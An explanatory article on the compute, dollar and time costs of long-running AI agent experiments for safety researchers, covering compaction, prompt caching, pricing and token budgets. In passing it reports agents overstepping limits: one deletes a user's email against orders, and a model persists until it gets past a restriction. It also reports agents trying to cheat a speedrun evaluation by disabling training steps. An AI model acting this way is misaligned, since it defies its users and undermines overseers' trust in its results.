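# The compute and wall-clock cost of long-running agent experiments for safety researchers

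## What a long-running agent experiment is and why safety researchers want them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. In a long-running agent experiment, researchers give an agent a goal and a place to work, let it run for hours, days or weeks, and then study the record of what it did. Safety researchers, who study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, want these experiments because some failures appear only late in a long task. They pay for all the text the model reads and writes, and they wait for as long as the agent works. Both the expense and the wait affect who can do this research.

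### One run, step by step

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from the first prompt until the agent stops. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how a run works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, using a user's small request for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

A piece of software called the scaffold (also called a harness) passes the user's request to the model. It supplies the model with tools, memory and instructions, and calls it again after each step. The scaffold first builds a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the agent's permissions for files and the network, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The provider's computers convert this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model produces new tokens in reply. Providers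 also measure and bill use in tokens.

In Bolin's example, the first reply contains some reasoning and a tool call that asks to run the command that prints the README file. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold runs the command and adds the reasoning, the request and the file's contents to the end of the prompt. One model call and the tool result that follows it make up one step. Each request from Codex carries the whole history, so for the second step the scaffold sends the entire extended prompt. If nothing shortens that history, the model receives the original instructions 300 times in a run of 300 steps.

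The history has to fit in the model's context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, input and output together. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single message, which can fill the window. Scaffolds therefore use compaction, which replaces the older part of the history with a summary when the history passes a set size. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model writes the summary itself. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, it keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. A run that lasts for days can be compacted many times, so late in the run the agent may be working from a summary of a summary of its first day.

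The run ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call, in this case to report that the diagram is in place. Experimenters usually set other end points too. In the evaluations for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, stops each run at a limit on tokens and time. An agent's inference budget is the most it may use, in tokens or dollars. Each run produces a transcript, which is a record of its prompts, replies, tool calls and results. Safety researchers mostly want this transcript, rather than the diagram that a Codex user wants.

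### Three meanings of "long"

A "two-week task" can mean one that would take a person two weeks, one that takes the agent a very large number of steps, or one that keeps the agent running for two weeks. These quantities can differ greatly.

METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful completion times. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time a task takes. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR warns that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent spends on it; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

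*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, uses "horizon" to mean the number of decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment that a task requires. By this measure, an easy task can have a very long horizon. Restocking a vending machine takes little skill, but an agent that has to keep the business going through months of simulated trading makes the same small decisions repeatedly.

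Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and end of a run. It depends on how fast the provider's computers produce tokens and how long the tools take. A command that lists files finishes at once, while one that trains another model can take hours in a single step.

A task that would take a human weeks can take an agent hours of wall-clock time. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark for long programming tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, agents rebuild whole programs without access to the source code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. This is a loose estimate, but even its lower end, about 80 working hours, is nearly six times the length of the run. A researcher who wants to know how an agent behaves in its second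 week of continuous work can't learn that from a 14-hour run, however hard the task was.

### What short tests can miss

Long-horizon behaviour is what an agent does over a long run that would not show up in a short test. It usually depends more on the number of steps and the accumulated history than on elapsed time, which is mostly a resource the experiment uses.

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it had at the start of a run. For example, an agent asked to tidy up a program without changing what it does might be adding features some hundreds of steps later. If the features work, the program would still pass a test that only checks whether the code runs. Chen and colleagues distinguish goal drift from loss of accuracy because an agent's objective can shift without its actions becoming less correct. Researchers therefore cannot measure drift by counting failed tasks.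 They need to design a task in which the original goal and its likely substitutes lead to visibly different actions, and follow those actions through the run.

Research on such questions is thin. In their first round of searching, Chen and colleagues found only 10 papers, out of 1,419, on the theory of long-run failure and the oversight of unattended agents. Further searches, aimed mostly at this gap, brought the number to 103. One person sorted the papers, largely by keyword rules, so the counts are rough.

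*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026), a narrative review, found no benchmark for goal drift during sustained operation, and no standard one for whether an agent stays aligned with its objective over hours or days. SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and WebArena, which tests web browsing, both consist of bounded episodes. The review does not claim to be complete, so it may have missed a benchmark. Its finding is also limited to benchmarks, which different groups can run and compare, and individual experiments on goal drift do exist.

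An agent can also lose an instruction all at once, when compaction removes it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she agreed. It started deleting messages anyway and continued while she typed orders to stop. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, the same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which removed the instruction.

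The AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1542*, also relies on Yue's report, so the stated cause is her own diagnosis. Her diagnosis is plausible, since *Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) found in controlled tests on seven models that violations of standing rules rose from 0% to 30% after compaction. Anthropic also warns that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance becomes clear only later. Researchers cannot observe this failure with a test inbox that never fills the context window.

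Small errors can build up as well. For example, an agent that keeps a shop's accounts might record a delivery of 10 crates as 100. It might then order no new stock, blame weak demand for the falling sales, and cut its prices. Each decision would be reasonable if the record were correct.

The simplest model of how errors accumulate assumes that each step independently has the same probability ε of going wrong, and that one error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per step, the probability of success is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. If the formula held, researchers could study accumulation without long runs, by measuring ε in short tests and calculating the rest.

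Chen and colleagues consider it a useful null model rather than a law, because real runs depart from it. One of their examples is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs that derail and rarely recover, with no clear connection to when the context window fills up. Outcomes are either fine or disastrous, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what makes a run end in disaster. They could not have found this pattern from an error rate measured in short tests.

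Other behaviour is too rare to turn up in a few short tests. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a file once in 1,000 steps on average. Ten tests of 20 steps each would have about an 18% chance of showing this at least once. A single run of 2,000 steps would have about an 86% chance, but so would a hundred tests of 20 steps, so rarity alone is a weak argument for long runs. Long runs become necessary when the behaviour depends on what happened earlier, for instance when the agent deletes files only after its disk has filled up or after many failed attempts.

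OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying, in one case for an hour until it got past a restriction. A test that stopped after half an hour would have recorded only failed attempts. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the unwanted behaviour, and the company paused access to the model and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and it now says that evaluations should reflect the length of real runs. OpenAI gives examples but no rates, so outsiders cannot tell how common the failures were.

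### The claim about cost

If some safety questions need long runs, then money and time may decide who can ask them. One common worry is that cost pushes this research into the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The argument has four links:

1. Long runs are expensive and slow. One MirrorCode run, for example, went on for 19 days and cost $2,600.
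2. A study needs many of them. A single run cannot separate a tendency from an accident, and a comparison between two models or two sets of instructions needs repeated runs of each.
3. Groups outside the laboratories, mainly in universities and nonprofits, cannot pay for that many runs or cannot wait for them.
4. The work therefore moves into the frontier laboratories, which ask different questions from those that outside researchers would ask.

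The first three links can largely be calculated from prices, numbers of runs, hours and budgets. Prices can fall, and researchers may be able to answer the same question with a cheaper design that uses fewer or shorter runs. A grant or free credits from a model company can also increase what an outside group can afford.

The fourth link needs different evidence because it connects a claim about causes to a claim about priorities. Even if most of this research does take place inside the laboratories, cost may not be the reason. The model in OpenAI's report was internal, so an outside group could not have bought a run on it at any price.

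## What one run costs in tokens and dollars

Researchers can estimate most of the price of a long run before they start it. Providers charge more per token for what a model writes (output) than for what it reads (input). An agent reads far more than it writes because the scaffold resends the history at every step.

### Why the bill grows faster than the run

Suppose a run begins with a fixed prompt of P tokens and each step adds a tokens to the history. The model reads P tokens at the first step, P + a at the second, P + 2a at the third, and so on. Over N steps this adds up to:

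input tokens = N·P + a·N(N − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. Once the history is much longer than the fixed prompt, doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the input.

An agent with a fixed prompt of 10,000 tokens might add 1,000 tokens at each step, 400 written by the model and 600 returned by tools. Over 200 steps, the fixed prompt accounts for 2 million input tokens and the growing history for 19.9 million, for a total of 21.9 million. The model writes only 80,000 tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the input costs $87.60 and the output $1.60, or about $89 in total. The first 100 steps cost about $25 and the second 100 about $65, because the history is longer in the second half.

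A single large tool result can more than double this total. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a research paper in PDF form takes about 125,000 tokens. If the agent opens one at step 10 and it stays in the history, the scaffold resends it in each of the remaining 190 steps, which adds almost 24 million input tokens and $95. Trimming long results avoids this expense, but the agent then works without the trimmed material.

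The squared growth can't go on forever, because the history eventually fills the context window. In the example, the prompt reaches 209,000 tokens after 200 steps. If the scaffold then compacts the history, the next step starts with a short prompt, and each further segment of 200 steps costs about as much as the first. Fifty such segments, or 10,000 steps, use about 1.1 billion input tokens and cost about $4,460. Without compaction, the same 10,000 steps would use 50 billion input tokens, cost about $200,000, and need a context window of 10 million tokens, about ten times what Anthropic and OpenAI offer for their largest models.

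Compaction also costs a little. The model has to write the summary, which then stays in the prompt throughout the next segment. A 5,000-token summary adds a million input tokens over 200 steps, or $4.

Compacting more often, every 100 steps, would reduce the cost of the 10,000 steps from $4,460 to about $2,460. But each compaction is another chance for the agent to lose an instruction, as seems to have happened with Summer Yue's inbox. Shortening the segments may therefore change the behaviour under study, so two runs with different compaction settings are not a clean comparison.

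### What prompt caching saves

So far the example assumes that the provider processes the whole prompt afresh at each step. Most of that work is unnecessary, because only the last 1,000 tokens are new. With prompt caching, the provider stores the text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it. Storing a piece of text (a "cache write") typically costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use of it (a "cache read") typically costs a tenth of the normal price.

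On those terms, the 200 steps write 209,000 tokens to the cache for $1.05 and read 21.7 million tokens from it for $8.68. Output adds $1.60, for a total of about $11, an eighth of the uncached price. Fifty segments cost about $570. Input tokens still grow with the square of the number of steps in each segment, but the price per token is much lower.

The example's prices are close to real ones. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 for input, $0.40 for cached input and $20 for output. Anthropic charges the same for Claude Opus 5.5's input and output, but $0.20 for cache reads. The table below shows what the same 200 steps would cost on four current models, using Anthropic's prices as of December 2026 and those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. All prices are in dollars per million tokens.

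| Model | Input | Cache read | Cache write | Output | 200 steps, uncached | 200 steps, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.125–0.625 | 0.50–2.50 | $9.08 | $1.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 5 | 20 | $89.20 | $6.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 0.20 | 10 | 40 | $178.40 | $9.63 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 1 | 12.50 | 50 | $223.00 | $28.30 |

Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, costs five times as much once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which happens at step 92 in this example. GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices double for the whole request above 272,000 tokens. The example stays below that threshold, but a scaffold that compacted later would exceed it.

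For long runs, the cache-read price matters more than the advertised input price. Fable 5.2's input price is twice that of Opus 5.5, but its bill with caching is only 38% higher because the two models have the same cache-read price. Astra's input price is two and a half times that of Opus 5.5, and its bill with caching is four times as high. These prices also change quickly. In October 2026, Anthropic charged $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and by December it had halved that price.

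The table uses the same step and token counts for all four models, but the models take different numbers of steps and split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A price list therefore can't show which model will finish a task most cheaply. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

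Caching also has a time limit, which matters for agents that use slow tools. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to cache text for five minutes and twice the input price to cache it for an hour. Suppose the agent in the example runs a 20-minute program at every step. The five-minute cache expires before each new call, so the researcher pays the write price for the entire history every time. The run then costs $111, which is more than it would cost without caching. With the one-hour cache, it costs about $12. The one-hour cache also expires if the program takes more than an hour, which can easily happen when an agent trains other models.

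Other charges are usually small compared with the cost of tokens. Anthropic's service for hosting agents adds $0.08 per hour while a session is running, or about $36 over 19 days, and web searches cost $10 per thousand. Anthropic and OpenAI both halve their prices for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests at once and waits for the results. That discount does little for a single agent, which needs the result of one step before it can take the next. Anthropic's hosted agents have no batch mode.

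### What measured runs have cost

MirrorCode reports the measured cost of some very long runs. An agent has to rebuild a program so that its output exactly matches the original's. It can run the original and read its documentation and some example tests. Epoch AI withholds about a third of the tests, so an agent cannot pass by storing a table of correct answers. The simple scaffold uses compaction and gives the model a command line, a file editor and a tool that scores its code on the visible tests.

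In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, who led the engineering, mentions runs of hundreds of millions to a billion tokens. With caching, the worked example costs about 52 cents per million input and output tokens combined. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost about $515. Many other programming benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task.

Opus 4.7's 14-hour rebuild of the bioinformatics toolkit gotree cost $251, or about $18 an hour. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect, though they do not count as solved under MirrorCode's strict rule. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the MirrorCode paper's figure of $100 to $400 for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild gotree in several programming languages. A researcher who budgeted $251 for each such run could therefore spend about 60% more or less than planned.

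The 19-day, $2,600 run cost about $5.70 an hour. It lasted 33 times as long as the gotree run but cost only ten times as much. Slow tools, a slow model, waits for the provider or lower model prices would each reduce the cost per hour. Researchers therefore can't safely estimate the cost of a run by multiplying its expected length by the hourly rate from someone else's experiment.

The experiments in the MirrorCode paper had no time limit, and they limited attempts to 1 billion tokens except on the largest programs. The 19-day run was on one of those programs, so the token limit did not apply. MirrorCode's public leaderboard now limits each attempt to 10 billion tokens and 7 days. Under those rules, the run would have ended on day 7, at a cost of about $960 if it spent money at a steady rate. The record would not include the 12 days of work that followed.

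*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) compared the costs of seven models on shorter runs. Each model made three attempts at each of 36 research and engineering tasks, such as making a piece of software faster, for a total of 756 runs. The tasks had time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The mean cost per run was $3.90 for LongCat-2.0, $4.30 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $16.50 for GPT-5.5, $33 for GLM-5.2 and $89.90 for Opus 4.7.

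These are estimates from public prices. Li and colleagues priced all input without cache discounts to compare the models on equal terms, so the actual bills could have been much lower. If the histories grew as they do in the worked example, caching would bring the Opus 4.7 figure down to about $11. The saving would be smaller if the cache expired because the agent waited more than a few minutes for an experiment to finish.

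Opus 4.7 cost more than five times as much as GPT-5.5 and scored slightly higher. Taking the best of three attempts at each task, it averaged 0.790 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.772 for GPT-5.5. Someone who only wants the tasks done might choose the cheaper model, but a safety researcher studying how Opus 4.7 behaves has to pay for it. The whole evaluation, including repeated runs and follow-up experiments, used about $100,000 worth of model time.

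### How many tokens a task needs

Researchers also need to know how large a budget their question requires. For *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran frontier models on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. It varied the token budget and recorded how the success rate, the reliability, the tokens per solved task and the hardest solvable task changed.

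Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit a specific weakness, needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

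Other experiments found similar patterns at larger budgets. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks against a company network and an industrial control system. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept improving across that range, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked early and then shrank.

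AISI also compared the tokens an agent needs to solve a task with the time a skilled person needs, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it counted the fewest tokens that any tested agent had used to solve it. Tokens grew roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary a good deal around this trend, and AISI says the detailed analysis is forthcoming.

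This growth is slower than the squared term in the token formula might suggest. Compaction could explain some of the difference, because over many segments it makes the total roughly proportional to the number of steps. Agents may also do more work per step on longer tasks.

AISI also gives rounded figures: an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. These figures rise too steeply to fit an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so a thousandfold rise in tokens implies an exponent of about 1.7. A 40-hour working week is 40 times as long as an hour, so another thousandfold rise implies about 1.9. If an hour-long task takes 1 million tokens, an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 gives 13 to 40 million for a week-long task. Loose rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even with an exponent of 1.0, an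 hour-long task would have to take 25 million tokens for a week-long task to take a billion. One possible reason is that AISI fitted the exponent to the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, while the rounded figures may describe more typical runs.

Two known cases also fall well below a billion tokens per week. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", a simulated network for practising attacks, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With the fitted exponents, a 40-hour task of the same kind would need about 50 to 60 million. For gotree, $251 pays for about 490 million tokens at the worked example's cached rate, or about 30 to 240 million per week of human work, using Epoch AI's estimate that the task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. Both calculations are rough, and the second depends on how Opus 4.7's prices compare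 with the example's, but they suggest planning for tens or hundreds of millions of tokens per week of human work. At the example's rate, 50 million tokens cost about $26 and a billion cost about $515.

### How a capped budget can give a wrong finding

Every experiment has some limit on tokens, and the longest tasks reach it first. With a limit of 10 million tokens, every run on "The Last Ones" would have failed. Those failures would not have shown that the attack was beyond the models, because a model that failed at that limit might succeed at a higher one.

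The limit can also distort a measurement across many tasks. AISI estimated time horizons on its cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in estimated time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

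AISI's exponent implies that a task 20 times as long needs at most 20 times as many tokens. If tokens had been the only obstacle, raising the token budget twentyfold should have lengthened the models' horizon at least twentyfold, but it grew about sevenfold. The comparison is loose, because the exponent describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires reliable success. Still, it suggests that many failures on long tasks have causes other than the token limit, and that a researcher can't assume a larger budget would have turned a given failure into a success.

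It can be hard to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it needed more tokens. Apple's configuration language pkl is one of the larger MirrorCode programs. When Adamczewski recorded the podcast, the best models had failed to rebuild programs of that size with up to about a billion tokens. He was unsure why, but guessed that they needed more tokens. Clark reports that Opus 4.7 later rebuilt pkl, which could be due to a bigger budget, a better model or both.

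A token limit also allows fewer steps than it might seem to, because the total normally counts the history again each time the model rereads it. In the worked example, a limit of 2.5 million tokens ends the run after 61 steps. A limit 20 times as large, 50 million tokens, with compaction every 200 steps, ends it after about 500 steps, which is only about eight times as many.

A token limit can make an agent look better behaved than it is. Suppose an agent starts to ignore one of its instructions after about 300 steps. With the 2.5-million-token limit, every run ends long before that, and the researcher reports no violations. The limit can also distort comparisons between models. If one model tends to print whole files and another prints only the lines it needs, the first will reach the limit after fewer steps and may appear safer only because it had fewer chances to misbehave.

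AISI now tests models at several budgets and checks whether the results are still improving at the largest one. If they are, it treats the score as a lower bound. Researchers who study behaviour can similarly report how many steps each run reached and how many runs ended because they hit the limit. They can then compare models over the same range of steps.

Raising the token limit on a single run is often affordable. In the worked example with caching, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the cost from about $2 to $26. In cyber tests with a 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run.

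## Whether falling token prices make long runs affordable

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls quickly, so a research group that can't afford a long run today could wait. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. It gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it. If the cost falls tenfold each year, the task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the estimated rate, getting the result of the 19-day, $2,600 MirrorCode run would cost $260 to $520 next year.

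But safety researchers often want to watch the newest model on the longest task it can attempt. Next year they will want a newer model and a longer task, so their costs may not fall even if token prices do.

### The price of a fixed level of performance

The cost of a result depends on the price per token and the number of tokens a model needs, which can move in opposite directions. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only threefold over those eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year, because GPT-5.2's tokens were nearly three times as expensive.

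Epoch AI's other estimates cover different periods and use different methods. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI now considers those data less than ideal for this question, partly because they don't account for reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

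*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest prices available at the time, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

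On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, they estimated that prices fell by a factor of 4.7 a year. The estimate uses 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half. SWE-bench Verified is also the only one of the three benchmarks where models work as agents, so the evidence is weakest for the kind of work that long runs involve.

A cheaper model with the same score can't replace the original in a study of how the original behaves. Epoch AI also notes that heavily distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

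In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that individual models became about 7% cheaper a year. A group that waits a year to run an experiment on the same model would therefore save very little. After adjusting for the rising capability of the models on sale, Zhu found that the price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). All of this fall came from better models that entered the market at prices close to those of the models they surpassed.

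Zhu's 40% drop is much smaller than the 80% to 90% drop that a 5- to 10-fold fall implies. Zhu measures the price of a token across the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues measure the cost of a result from the cheapest models, over a different period. Zhu also leaves out discounts for prompt caching. Cache reads make up most of a long run's bill, so an agent's costs could have changed differently from Zhu's figure.

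Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on the months chosen. February and September 2025 account for half of the fall, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. If the calculation began one month later, the annual fall would be 35% instead of 40%. If it included August 2026, the fall would be 52%, but Zhu took that month's prices from a different source and attributes the extra drop to the change of source.

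Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which is closer to what an experimenter pays. Depending on the method and the starting month, this price rose by 36% a year from April 2025, more than doubled from September 2025, or fell by 38% a year from March 2026. The interval for each estimate includes zero change. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version, and we cannot tell from the current data whether completed tasks are getting cheaper or more expensive.

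### What the newest model costs

Ben Cottier, lead author of Epoch AI's earlier price study, said in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, that a given level of performance quickly gets cheaper, but reasoning models' results keep improving as users spend more on running them. Evaluators who want to know the best a new model can do therefore have a reason to spend more.

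Fixed-performance prices also can't show a decline for tasks that no model could do before, because those tasks have no earlier price to compare against. In a comparison of ways to measure capability, METR points out that the cost of reaching a score is finite only if the model can reach it.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running each benchmark's record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching older records fell. They had only five to seven record holders per benchmark, so the rate is uncertain. Across all the models in their data, the cost of running GPQA-Diamond rose, while the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed about level, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test. They warn that such bills can strain small academic groups, particularly in studies that need many models or several benchmarks.

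A group with a fixed budget fell further behind on some benchmarks than on others. On GPQA-Diamond, the record score improved 48% faster than scores adjusted for cost, which suggests that much of the progress came from spending more. The difference was only 12% on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on the mathematics problems. Newer models can also be cheaper to run than older ones. Opus 4.7 completed MirrorCode tasks for a third of what Opus 4.1 had cost.

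### Cost per hour of human work

A more expensive run may also complete more work. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether agents were becoming more expensive for each hour of human work they replace. He divides the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need for it. If an agent spends $240 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $120, however long the agent itself runs.

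Ord's data come from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. Each curve rises and then flattens, and Ord marks two points on it. At the "sweet spot", the model's hourly cost is lowest. At the "saturation point", a 10% increase in spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%.

At the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost per task rose nearly 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, while the task length less than tripled. On 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per task, and it fails half the time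 at that length.

Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. But the chart covers only a few models, and METR appears to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of the older o1, so their true costs could be several times lower. Ord also compares costs with time horizons rather than release dates, and does not calculate the trend numerically. Epoch AI objects that every model in the analysis was among the best when it came out, so the comparison doesn't show how cheap the same work becomes later.

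Bills might also rise because agents take on larger tasks, according to Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Redwood Research expects that, over a range of task lengths, a task twice as long costs about twice as much for both an agent and a person, so the bill grows but the agent's cost stays at the same fraction of the human cost. Beyond that range, extra spending has diminishing returns and the fraction rises. Redwood Research argues that only gains from raising this fraction should count as "inference scaling", because they can't continue once an agent costs as much as a person.

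Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from agents completing longer tasks at the same low fraction of human cost. Its post illustrates the argument with data it labels as fake, so it clarifies the question but provides no measurements. In AISI's fit from the cheapest successful runs, tokens grew no faster than human time, which is consistent with Redwood Research's view. Ord's figures for GPT-5 show how steeply costs can rise once a model approaches its limit.

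Both arguments depend on whether the cost of a frontier task grows faster than its length. In one of Ord's examples, the length of tasks and the cost of running agents on them both triple each year, so the hourly cost stays the same. An employer would have no reason to object to that, but a research group's bill would triple.

Suppose an agent always costs a tenth of what a person would, and the person costs $120 an hour. Running the agent then costs $24 for a two-hour task and $480 for a 40-hour task. An employer saves 90% either way. A research group with $10,000 can pay for 416 runs of the two-hour task, but only 20 of the 40-hour task. The group would not have paid a person to do the task, so the saving on wages does not help its budget. Even if Ord is wrong about hourly costs, the group could still run out of money.

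### When a person becomes the better buy

METR (2026) has proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which it achieves at least as much as a person with the same budget. Agents tend to make quick progress on small budgets and then slow down, while people keep improving, so people do better once the budget is large enough. If an agent did better at every budget, its expenditure horizon would have no finite value.

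METR estimated the human effort behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It asked two frequent contributors how long their improvements had taken and used a language model to estimate the effort behind other entries. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR describes the figure as highly uncertain.

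METR then started six agents from a version of the code that people had already improved many times. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each run could cost up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the final code. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 made one of about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. METR did not test any newer models.

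A company can use an expenditure horizon to decide when to stop paying an agent and hire someone, but a safety researcher can't use it to estimate what an observation will cost. GPT-5 had an expenditure horizon of about zero, but researchers who wanted to study its behaviour over the whole run still had to pay for all of it. Such runs can be worth studying even when the agent achieves little. The Decoder reports that the agents repeatedly tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

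METR also paid for hardware, and cheaper tokens would not reduce that cost. The agents had continuous use of four servers with Nvidia H100 chips to test their ideas, and these experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If a $10,000 run spends 10% to 30% of its budget on tokens, a tenfold fall in token prices would still leave a bill of $7,300 to $9,100. METR thinks its setup was inefficient and that a better one would cost much less. Still, agents that train other models will always need computing power for that training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of hardware performance falls by about 30% a year, far more slowly than they estimate the cost of using models is falling.

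### When the bill rises and when it falls

Suppose that tokens make up nearly all of a run's cost, and that in a year the price per token falls by a factor of f while the number of tokens in a frontier task grows by a factor of g. The cost then changes by a factor of g/f, so it falls if g is smaller than f and rises if g is larger. The table below applies this to a run that costs $1,000 today, assuming that the same rates hold for two years.

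| Fall in price per token (f) | Growth in tokens (g) | Change in bill (g/f) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | $200 | $40 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 | $400 | $160 |
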